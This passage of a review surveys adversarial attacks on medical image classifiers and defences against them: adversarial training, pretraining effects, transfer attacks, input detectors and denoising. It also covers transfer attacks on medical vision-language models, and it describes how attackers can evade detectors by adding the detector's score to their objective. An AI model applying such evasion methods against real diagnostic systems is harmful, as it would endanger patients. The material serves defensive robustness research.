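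RTDA also gave better-calibrated probabilities than plain adversarial training on high-contrast X-rays and mammograms. But only RTDA's training included high-contrast copies, so this shows that augmentation helps a network handle the kinds of changes included in its training. It doesn't show that RTDA would help with scans from another hospital.

The ultrasound figures may also be too high. The 3,119 images are frames from only 195 videos. If frames from one video ended up in both the training and the test data, the networks could do well by recognising patients. All the attacks were 20-step PGD, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues plan to test others.

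### Weak attacks and very small datasets

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four compact networks on seven MedMNIST datasets with only 50 images per class and no adversarial training, then attacked the networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. All four did very badly even under these weak attacks, so a compact design doesn't protect a network by itself.

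The ranking of the four is much less certain. ABMIL, which came first under PGD, kept 30% of its clean performance on average, compared with 18% for ZACH-ViT, the network the study was designed to test. But ABMIL's clean performance was often poor. On BloodMNIST it scored 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best network scored 0.634. A low clean score leaves less room to fall, which can make a network look more robust than it is, the same problem as with MART on Messidor. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero point this out and don't claim that any of the networks is robust.

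A similar test with adversarially trained networks would be more useful, because hospitals with 50 images per class are the most likely to copy settings from CIFAR-10. Seven datasets and five random starting points, as in this study, would be enough to see whether one method consistently performs best.

### Choosing ε, β and a method

The principle of adversarial training carries over from natural images to medical scans. Every careful test, including those by Han and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues, has found that training on attacked images makes a network much harder to fool with attacks that stay within the perturbation budget used in training.

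The perturbation budget (ε) normally used for CIFAR-10 doesn't suit medical images, and many researchers have already stopped using it. The model-size study trained at 3/255 on chest X-rays, 1/255 on skin images and 10/255 on OCT. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues set their budgets for X-rays and ultrasound by finding where the ordinary network's accuracy began to fall. This is convenient for training, but the threat model should depend on what an attacker could do unnoticed, not on the network's weakness. It would be better to set ε by asking radiologists how large a perturbation has to be before they see it or change their diagnosis.

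A single ε may not suit all the scans in one dataset, since a faint lesion can disappear under a perturbation that leaves a large tumour obvious. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a separate budget for each training image. The budget starts small and grows after each pass through the data. If PGD finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the network's prediction, the method shrinks the budget to halfway between its current size and the distance to the decision boundary. The paper also found plain adversarial training very sensitive to the chosen ε, so it is worth trying several values on any new kind of scan.

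Results for TRADES also depend on its weight β. *SORA* (2026) uses β = 6, the value its inventors recommend for CIFAR-10, while *Generalist++* (2025) uses β = 1 to represent methods that favour clean accuracy. In the original TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. That 7.47-point gain is larger than the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst methods on Dong and colleagues' Wide-ResNet. Their description of the experiments gives no value for β, so it is unclear whether TRADES did badly on ResNet-18 because of the method or because of the β they used.

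There is no good evidence that any of these methods is best for scans in general. HAT has the best record on larger networks, but by margins too small to rely on. Developers would do better to tune plain PGD training and one or two alternatives on their own scans, with equal effort for each, and compare their balanced accuracy under the full AutoAttack over several training runs. If the methods score within a few points of each other, PGD training is a reasonable default because it has the fewest settings to get wrong.

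## What ImageNet and other pretraining carries over to scans

Most developers of medical classifiers start with weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tune them on scans. This usually raises clean accuracy when scans are scarce. It can also make the classifier easier to fool, partly because an attacker can download the same weights and because the network keeps patterns from ImageNet that an attacker can reverse. On photographs, starting from adversarially trained ImageNet weights removes much of this weakness, but few studies have tested this directly on scans.

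### When the attacker starts from the same weights

Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the hospital's network (the target) or send it test images, so must compute the perturbations on a surrogate network.

They used three public collections: 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small patches of lymph node slides, some containing cancer. For each collection, they trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting from both ImageNet and random weights. They attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD at ε = 0.02 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5/255. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs, when the two networks had the same training images.

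| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Random, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet, same design | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
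| ImageNet | ImageNet, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, an attacker completely reversed the target model's ranking of images by using a surrogate with the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining. When both models started from random weights instead, the AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.44. As a control, the researchers shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. This barely changed the AUC, so the damage came from the pattern.

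The retinal results suggest that pretraining shared by the target and surrogate is a greater risk than pretraining itself. A pretrained target kept an AUC of 0.80 against attacks built on a surrogate that had started from random weights. The chest X-ray results are less clear, because the pretrained target's AUC fell to 0.55 even when the surrogate had started from random weights.

On retinal images and X-rays, pretraining helped attacks transfer between networks of different designs as well as between networks of the same design. Pretrained networks of the same design start from identical weights, which could explain their shared weaknesses, but networks of different designs cannot. Bortsova and colleagues therefore suggest that both networks retain similar features from ImageNet, so their decision boundaries lie close together and a perturbation that pushes an image across one often pushes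 it across the other.

On lymph node slides, by contrast, pretraining made attacks transfer less easily. Attacks between networks of the same design left an AUC of 0.61 when the networks were pretrained and 0.41 when they were randomly initialised. Pretraining also did not improve clean AUC on the slides, whereas it added 0.08 on retinas and 0.03 on X-rays. The researchers conclude that the more a network benefits from ImageNet, the more it keeps of what it learned there, and the more easily attacks transfer. This is plausible, but it rests on three datasets.

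These results help explain why Finlayson's black-box attack, in which the target and surrogate were both pretrained ResNet-50s, was so effective on retinas.

### Private training data as a partial defence

A hospital might train its network on scans that the attacker does not have. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues split each collection into halves with no patients in common. They trained the target network on one half and surrogates of the same design on various sets of images. All the networks started from random weights.

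| Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same half as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| The other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The attack was weaker on all three kinds of scan when the attacker's model and the target model were trained on different images, even though both halves of the data came from the same source. An attacker using scans from another hospital might do even worse.

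Private data protected a pretrained retinal network much less. In another experiment, the researchers trained target networks on a tenth of one half of each dataset (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 slide patches) and surrogates on all of the other half. When target and surrogate had the same design and both started from ImageNet weights, the retinal AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.13, while the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.58 on X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on slides. A clinic that fine-tunes a standard network on a few thousand retinal photographs should therefore not count on keeping those photographs private to protect it.

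The performance of the small target networks with random starting weights hardly changed under attack. But the retina network had a clean AUC of only 0.61, so there was little performance for an attack to remove. The slide network is better evidence, because it worked reasonably well and its AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems publish fewer details of their designs and consider custom networks, private data and random starting weights. They add that these measures should supplement other defences and should not significantly reduce performance. Random starting weights would reduce it significantly on retinal images, where AUC fell without ImageNet pretraining by 0.08 with about 39,000 images and by 0.27 with about 3,900. These losses are larger than the drop in clean performance from adversarial training in most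 of the experiments on scans. On lymph node slides, performance did not fall without ImageNet pretraining. Random starting weights also provide no secrecy if an attacker steals the trained network.

### The same ε is easier to see on an X-ray

The study's first authors also compared original and altered images side by side. At ε = 0.02, the perturbation was subtle but visible on chest X-rays and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and slides. They suggest that differences in colour, contrast, uniformity and resolution may be responsible. An automatic measure of image similarity also gave different results for the three kinds of scan. A perturbation budget that is invisible on one kind of scan may therefore be visible on another.

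This was an informal check by computer scientists on a sample of images, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. It still qualifies Ma's conclusion, drawn from white-box tests, that medical classifiers are easy to attack. When the attacker lacked the model's weights, perturbations often became visible before they did the most damage. On X-rays, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.06 lowered the AUC under transferred PGD only from 0.57 to 0.45.

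FGSM, normally the weaker attack, transferred better than PGD on retinal photographs, reducing the AUC to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PGD. PGD's many steps may fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. A developer who tests a network only with transferred PGD could overestimate its safety.

### Non-robust features that survive fine-tuning

Pretraining could also make a network more vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, tested this on six photograph datasets and on Alphabet, their own set of noisy images of letters. They trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset from random weights and fine-tuned another from ImageNet weights. Their attacks used ε = 0.5, probably half of one 8-bit grey level, since 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 could turn any photograph plain grey. Each cell gives accuracy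 on clean images, under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% / 40.23% / 5.61% | 89.78% / 15.70% / 1.04% |
| Flowers | 61.29% / 55.96% / 3.48% | 91.98% / 27.86% / 11.35% |
| Cars | 74.54% / 53.61% / 3.46% | 81.25% / 18.57% / 2.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% / 57.33% / 18.61% | 95.54% / 1.34% / 0.41% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% / 99.92% / 99.69% | 99.94% / 2.90% / 0.00% |

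Under PGD, the pretrained networks were far more fragile than those trained from a random start on every dataset. Under AutoAttack, the difference was much smaller on Pets and Cars, where neither network kept more than 6% accuracy, and it reversed on Flowers. PGD was evidently too weak to reveal how fragile the randomly initialised Flowers network was, since that network kept 39.31% accuracy even when the researchers quadrupled PGD's budget. The evidence that pretraining causes fragility is strong for CIFAR-10 and Alphabet but weak for the ordinary photographs in Pets, Cars and Flowers.

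To find the source of the weakness, Zhang and colleagues then computed universal perturbations on the ImageNet network before fine-tuning and added them to images from the new tasks. These perturbations clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the networks trained from random initialisation. The fine-tuned networks must therefore still have been responding to patterns from ImageNet.

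In a second test on Alphabet, the researchers computed a universal perturbation on the finished fine-tuned network, then tried it on versions of it from earlier in training. It worked from almost the first batch, before the network could have learned much from the letters. The perturbation looks like noise to a person, whereas the one for the network trained from a random start contains visible strokes of the letter the attacker wants the network to report.

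Robustness also depends on how much of the network the developer fine-tunes. Fine-tuning only the final layer leaves every ImageNet feature in place, and PGD then reduced accuracy on Pets to 3.38%, compared with 15.70% after fine-tuning the whole network. Larger pretrained networks were more robust, with average accuracy under attack rising from 16.71% for ResNet-18 to 29.64% for a network about eleven times its size. In the model-size study on scans, by contrast, smaller undefended networks were more robust, but they had started from random weights.

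The loss of robustness tended to be larger for datasets less like ImageNet, and it was largest for CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. Scans also differ greatly from ImageNet photographs, so this pattern suggests that pretraining would make medical networks much less robust. However, Zhang and colleagues tested no scans. On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, pretraining barely improved accuracy and did the most harm to robustness. Bortsova's group found that it did not improve accuracy on lymph node slides either, but in their main experiment it did not make the networks more vulnerable. Both results could be right, because only one group gave the attacker the networks' weights. Running a white-box AutoAttack on pretrained and randomly initialised slide networks would be a fairer comparison.

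### Starting from robust ImageNet weights

If fine-tuning preserves features, a developer could start from a network that has learned robust ones. Bortsova and colleagues recount that Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika tried this in 2019 by adversarially training networks on ImageNet and then adversarially fine-tuning them on CIFAR images. This made the networks substantially more robust, whereas ordinary ImageNet pretraining before the same fine-tuning brought no benefit.

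A year later, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Hadi Salman and colleagues, examined clean accuracy instead. On 12 new classification tasks, robust ImageNet networks matched or beat ordinary ones after fine-tuning, although the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. If that held for scans, a hospital could start from robust weights without losing clean accuracy.

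Zhang and colleagues compared several combinations at the same small budget as before. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Pets | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 89.78% / 15.70% | 81.25% / 18.57% | 78.93% / 22.30% | 95.54% / 1.34% |
| Robust, ordinary | 86.02% / 75.44% | 61.87% / 45.49% | 70.48% / 44.50% | 95.78% / 66.10% |
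| Ordinary, adversarial | 40.28% / 31.56% | 70.38% / 44.04% | 70.35% / 52.77% | 80.68% / 74.53% |
| Robust, adversarial | 71.52% / 64.49% | 65.39% / 59.02% | 67.54% / 58.48% | 90.88% / 86.93% |
| Robust, smoothed | 86.48% / 77.73% | 64.83% / 53.46% | 70.04% / 47.93% | 95.62% / 88.63% |

Networks that started from adversarially trained weights kept much of their robustness even after ordinary fine-tuning. That would be convenient for a hospital, since someone else has already done the adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. However, the perturbation budget is tiny, and AutoAttack might remove some of the gains, as it did for the networks with random starting weights.

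When the researchers replaced ordinary pretraining with robust pretraining and kept ordinary fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets, including a 19-point fall on Cars. This looks inconsistent with the results of Salman's group, but that group searched for the best network design and pretraining ε for its comparison. Robust pretraining may preserve clean accuracy only if the developer tunes ε.

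The last row of the table is the researchers' own method. During fine-tuning, it penalises the network according to how steeply its features change around each image:

max over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

Here f(x) is the list of features the network extracts from image x, and x′ is any image within ε of x. On letters, this quantity averaged 367.4 for features learned on ImageNet and 32.9 for features learned on the letters themselves, so the same small change to an image moved the ImageNet features about 11 times as far. Adding the penalty gave the best accuracy under attack on five of the seven datasets.

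### What a larger benchmark found in 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more starting points, at a more realistic perturbation budget of ε = 4/255. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, with both plain adversarial training and TRADES, then tested them with AutoAttack under three norms and with common corruptions such as blur. They had small training sets in mind, and mention medical imaging as an example.

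The best type of pretraining depended on how much computation went into fine-tuning. Robust pretraining was clearly better when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network for only five passes through the data, or trained only its final layer. When they fine-tuned the whole network for 50 passes, ordinary supervised pretraining did best, and convolutional networks pretrained on large datasets were often among the top performers. Robust pretraining also helped less in larger networks.

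Only five of the 40 networks had robust pretraining, all of it on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, whereas some of the others were pretrained on much larger collections. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the pretraining method from that of the amount of data. Still, it suggests that long adversarial fine-tuning can make up for a lack of robust pretraining, which is unexpected given the small-budget experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

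These results are averages over six datasets, so a hospital cannot use them to predict performance on scans. Robust ImageNet weights are free to download, so a direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could fine-tune the same network on the same scans from ordinary, robust and random weights, with and without adversarial training, and run AutoAttack on all six versions. Until more researchers do this, the evidence for using robust ImageNet weights in medicine will come mainly from photographs.

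### Making scans look more like photographs

*Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation* (Chen and Luo, 2024) uses ordinary ImageNet weights and changes the scans instead. Chen and Luo reasoned that a pretrained network is fragile on scans because scans have simpler textures and no colour. Their method puts two small networks in front of the pretrained one. The first adjusts the scan's texture, and the second converts the scan to a colour image. All three networks are trained together on the diagnostic task.

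Colouring a scan could erase signs of disease, so the training loss also penalises changes in texture. It measures texture by counting how often each pair of grey levels occurs a fixed distance apart, and compares the counts before and after colouring. This penalty has a weight of 2%, and the ordinary classification loss 98%.

On brain MRI, chest CT and chest X-rays, the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.9 points. On one kind of scan, the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 20% under most attacks at 1/255, while the adapted network kept about 80% under PGD and 60% under a variant of PGD with momentum. At 3/255, the adapted network kept about 40% under two of the weaker attacks. The method gave no useful protection on breast ultrasound, and it lowered the clean accuracy of a DenseNet-121 there from 73.0% to 68.3%. The ultrasound percentages fit a test set of 63 images, which would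 make that drop a difference of three images.

All four attacks rely on gradients, and passing the image through two extra networks could make gradients less useful without making the classifier more robust. At least one attack also seems badly tuned, since its many steps did less damage to the undefended network than FGSM's single step. Chen and Luo did not run AutoAttack, whose Square attack would help rule out gradient masking. They also did not test whether the benefit comes from making scans resemble photographs or just from the additional layers.

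### Pretraining on medical images

Networks can also be pretrained on medical images instead of photographs. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images, by testing whether networks learn shortcuts. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Shortcuts can mislead a network as adversarial attacks can, although they are not attacks themselves, and some of those tested were too faint for a person to see.

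An artefact, such as a small tag or slight smoothing, was added to varying proportions of the training scans that showed disease. In the test images, it was added to the healthy scans instead. On lung CT, the ImageNet network's AUC on these test images fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the link between tag and disease in training grew stronger, while RadImageNet's fell to 0.22. With smoothing, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. The two networks performed about equally well on ordinary test images, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

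ImageNet pretraining does not seem to have created this weakness, since networks with random starting weights relied on the shortcuts about as much on CT. Pretraining on RadImageNet's medical images therefore appears to have provided some protection that photographs did not. But when the artefact was faint noise on chest X-rays, which RadImageNet does not include, networks pretrained on either dataset did equally badly.

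A hospital could also pretrain on its own scans without labels, a method called self-supervised learning. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* that this method produced more robust networks than fully supervised training, both for detecting pneumonia on X-rays and for outlining organs on CT. The resulting weights would also be private, so an attacker could not download them to build a surrogate, as they could with ImageNet weights.

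### From one X-ray collection to three others

Dong and colleagues tested whether robustness learned on one collection of scans carries over to others. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to match images with text. After training, CLIP can classify an X-ray by comparing it with disease names, so it needs no labelled examples from a new hospital.

Their version had already been pretrained on radiology images. They adversarially fine-tuned it on MIMIC, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and tested it on three other collections without further training. They compared three fine-tuning methods. TeCoA trains the network to match an attacked image with the correct text. PMG-FT also keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original network. FARE uses no labels and trains the network to give an attacked image the same features that the original network gave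 the clean one. The table shows AUC on clean images, then under 20-step PGD.

| X-ray collection | TeCoA | PMG-FT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.857 / 0.685 | 0.850 / 0.688 | 0.866 / 0.694 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.674 / 0.526 | 0.692 / 0.538 | 0.702 / 0.541 |
| PadChest | 0.602 / 0.483 | 0.619 / 0.495 | 0.627 / 0.505 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the robustness generalises effectively, but predictions under attack remain useful only on CheXpert, where the AUC is 0.694. They are only slightly better than guessing on ChestX-ray14 and no better than guessing on PadChest, which has 192 diseases, many of them rare. An undefended network would probably have done much worse, with an AUC well below 0.5, but the comparison does not include one, so neither the gain in robustness nor the loss of clean accuracy can be measured.

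FARE performed best on all three datasets, both with and without an attack, but by small margins. It might suit hospitals with many unlabelled scans, since it can be trained without diagnoses.

The experiment tests transfer between sets of chest X-rays, which share the same anatomy and many of the same diseases, so it provides no evidence that robustness learned on photographs would carry over to scans. It is still relevant in practice, because a manufacturer could adversarially train one network and sell it to many hospitals.

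### Medical foundation models

Medical CLIP is an early example of a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain once and adapt to many tasks. Adaptation often changes very little of the network. *BAPLe++* (2026), a study of a different threat in which the attacker tampers with training, adapts four widely used medical models by adjusting only the text prompts and keeping the rest of each network frozen. On photographs, networks whose features stayed frozen were the most fragile, so classifiers built this way could inherit nearly every weakness of the original.

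*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a faint, fixed noise pattern that disrupts the features a model extracts from microscope slides. The pattern worked on images from outside the dataset used to compute it, and it degraded models that the researchers had not used. Hirano's universal patterns, by contrast, often failed on other network designs. If many hospitals build on the same public model, an attacker could compute a pattern from that model without knowing anything about each hospital's own classifier.

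Newer systems that combine an image network with a language model to answer written questions about a scan are no safer by default. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), models with ordinary fine-tuning answered well on clean scans, but PGD reduced their accuracy to about 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. Adversarial fine-tuning kept performance much higher under attack. Models that reasoned before answering also did better under attack than those that answered directly, although they did worse on clean images.

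Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect these systems either. *When Background Matters* (2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack with a success score of 0.672 on InternVL, an open general-purpose model, and 0.340 on MedVLM-R1, a medical one. It scored 0.408 on Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer Gemini models have since replaced, compared with 0.274 for an earlier attack. The researchers attribute the lower scores on MedVLM-R1 and Gemini to those models' step-by-step reasoning. But the two also differ from InternVL in training data and other ways, so a fairer test would attack the same model with reasoning on and off.

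## Detecting, denoising and certifying instead of retraining

A hospital that has bought a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can add a defence around it. A detector flags scans that seem to have been altered, and a denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the scan is classified. Classifying many noisy copies of the scan and taking a vote can also provide a mathematical guarantee that perturbations below a certain size won't change the result. Detectors have had excellent scores on scans, but mostly against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. Denoising has lowered clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training often does, and the guarantees cover only very small perturbations.

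### Measuring how unusual a scan's features are

Ma and colleagues, who concluded that medical classifiers are easy to attack, also found the attacks easy to detect. Their detectors look at a scan's features, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from it. One method, kernel density, measures how close these features are to those of training scans from the class that the network has chosen:

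KD(x) = (1/N) · Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖² / s²)

Here z(x) is the list of features, the sum runs over the N training scans in that class, and s sets how quickly a scan's contribution fades with distance. A training scan with identical features contributes 1 and a distant one almost 0. An attack may push a scan of a healthy retina across the boundary into "diseased" without moving it close to any real scan of a diseased retina, in which case its density is low.

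The second method, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses the distances r₁ to rₙ from a scan to its n nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/n) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₙ)]

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a point to its nearest neighbours give a value of about 1.7, while distances of 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4 give about 7.6. The value is high when the neighbours are all almost equally far away, which tends to happen when the point is outside the region where real images lie. Ma and colleagues calculated it at every layer of the network. Their third detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, trained directly on the features.

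They trained each detector on clean and attacked versions of the same scans and tested it on other scans. The table shows the AUC under FGSM, then under PGD. The AUC here is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked scan as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.993 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
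| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.942 / 0.995 | 0.784 / 0.952 | 0.648 / 0.927 |
| Random forest on features | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.995 |

The random forest also scored above 0.98 against two further attacks. Ma and colleagues explain these scores with heat maps of the regions that most affect the network's answer. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the important region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On scans it moved from the lesion to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. A network trained to find one disease normally responds to a small part of the scan, so a response elsewhere stands out. Ma and colleagues show only a few heat maps, but these suggest that an attacker might escape detection by concentrating the perturbation on the diseased region, as they themselves propose.

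They also report that detectors trained on a single attack detected the others with an AUC of 1.000 every time. But training and testing used the same underlying scans, so the detectors had already processed every clean image. The result is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar attack on a new patient's scan.

### Smaller perturbations and false alarms

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on the lung CT, mammography and brain MRI collections from the 2021 experiments on adversarial training. The best detector was a ResNet-50 trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. At ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, it was right on 100% of CT images and mammograms and 90.0% of MRI images. A random forest was right on only 67.1% of mammograms, where guessing would give 50%.

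All five detectors did worse as the perturbation shrank. Training them on smaller perturbations helped until the clean and attacked images became too similar for the detectors to learn the difference. Joel and colleagues argue that such weak attacks are also less likely to change the diagnosis. This is true in general, but in the 2021 experiments a perturbation of 0.002 was enough to make the lung CT classifier wrong on most images. An 8-bit file would round away a change that small, but a file that keeps the CT scanner's full range could preserve it.

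They then compared detection with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images at ε = 0.004:

| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The comparison favours the detector because Joel and colleagues excluded the attacked images it caught. A flagged scan gets no diagnosis until a doctor reads it, whereas the adversarially trained network has to diagnose every scan. Even so, on MRI the detector's mistakes left the system 14 points behind adversarial training.

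Another kind of detector needs no training. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise to a scan and measure how much the classifier's output changes. An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern, so noise can disrupt it and move the output back towards the original diagnosis, while the output for a clean scan barely changes. They repeat this eight times and flag the scan if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes on clean scans.

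On chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, this method caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude failed attacks and images that the classifier had misclassified before the attack. When all 624 test X-rays were included for one network, the detection rate was 86.1%, although some of the misses were failed attacks that would have done no harm.

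A 3.0% false alarm rate matters little if a radiologist reads every scan anyway. In an automatic screening programme, someone would have to read an extra 300 scans for every 10,000 clean ones. The resulting delays are still less serious than the wrong diagnoses that a less accurate classifier may make.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these experiments used attacks designed to fool the classifier alone. An attacker who also has the detector can look for a perturbation that maximises

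L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

where L is the classifier's loss, D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. PGD can climb this combined objective just as it climbs the loss. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detectors which look effective against fixed attacks may fail once their own score enters the objective, and recommends attacking every detector directly.

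Medical detectors have this weakness. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that ordinary attacks push an image's features in one fixed direction until they become outliers, which is why detectors can detect the attacks. The paper's own attack adds a constraint that keeps the features within the normal range, and it bypassed a range of leading detectors on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The high scores of Ma and colleagues therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

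Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that their noise test resists informed attackers because it is difficult to create a perturbation that survives noise, but they did not test this. Their iterative attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could continue past that point and average the gradient over many noisy copies to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

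There is also a theoretical reason to think that a robust detector is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. Florian Tramèr proved in 2021 that a detector that withstands informed attackers at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the diagnosis for that image. If an attacker has changed a scan by at most ε/2, the original scan is one such image. Any other is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its diagnosis were wrong. The search is far too slow to use in practice.

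A detector also cannot remove a trade-off that comes from overlapping diagnoses. If an altered image of a diseased patient looks exactly like an unaltered image of a healthy one, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a detector that flags one must flag the other.

### Denoising and voting

Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, try to recover the correct diagnosis instead of rejecting the scan. Their method works around an existing classifier:

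1. Make 10,000 copies of the scan and add different random noise to each. The main version uses salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.
2. Clean each copy with a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it.
3. Run the unmodified classifier on all the copies.
4. Return the most common diagnosis, or none if its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance.

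The method also gives the doctor a confidence score, K(n₁ − n₂)/n, where K is the number of possible diagnoses, n is the number of copies, and n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two diagnoses. With three possible diagnoses, 10,000 copies, and top votes of 7,000 and 2,000, the score is 1.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that when there are three possible diagnoses, a doctor should review any result that scores below 1.

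The method was tested on chest X-rays showing Covid-19, viral pneumonia or neither, and on DermaMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel skin images. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, MedRDF | Skin, ordinary | Skin, MedRDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% / 0% | 91.2% / 89.6% | 74.1% / 0% | 69.0% / 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% / 0% | 91.6% / 91.2% | 73.0% / 0.9% | 68.7% / 66.4% |
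| AG-Sononet-16 | 93.4% / 0% | 87.0% / 88.6% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 68.3% / 68.2% |

Even with the weights unchanged, clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues understate this drop when they compare MedRDF with other defences. For ResNet-18 on X-rays, they pair the median-filter version's results under attack with a clean accuracy of 95.6% from a version that uses a different filter.

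The accuracies under attack are probably much too high. AG-Sononet was more accurate on attacked X-rays than on clean ones, and under a seven-step PGD attack the ResNet-50 version scored 78.5% on skin images, ten points above its clean accuracy. A competent attack on the whole system would not raise its accuracy. Xu and colleagues appear to have generated the attacks against the classifier alone and then passed the images through the noise and the filter, so the results measure how well MedRDF withstands an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

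Filtering can also erase signs of disease. A median filter with a 3 × 3 pixel window removes a 2 × 2 bright spot, because at most four of the nine pixels in any window are bright. A 3 × 3 spot loses its corners. A lung nodule that has shrunk to three pixels across would therefore be badly damaged, and voting can't restore it because every copy goes through the same filter. Xu and colleagues criticise image compression for losing small lesions, but they report only overall accuracy for their own method, so it is unclear whether it loses them too.

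The delay is easier to control. Classifying one X-ray took 3.8 seconds with 10,000 copies and 0.1 seconds with 100, and using fewer copies lowered accuracy by only about one point under most of the attacks.

A neural network can also do the denoising. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, to clean children's chest X-rays. PGD lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder improved it by up to 16%, leaving much of the loss unrecovered.

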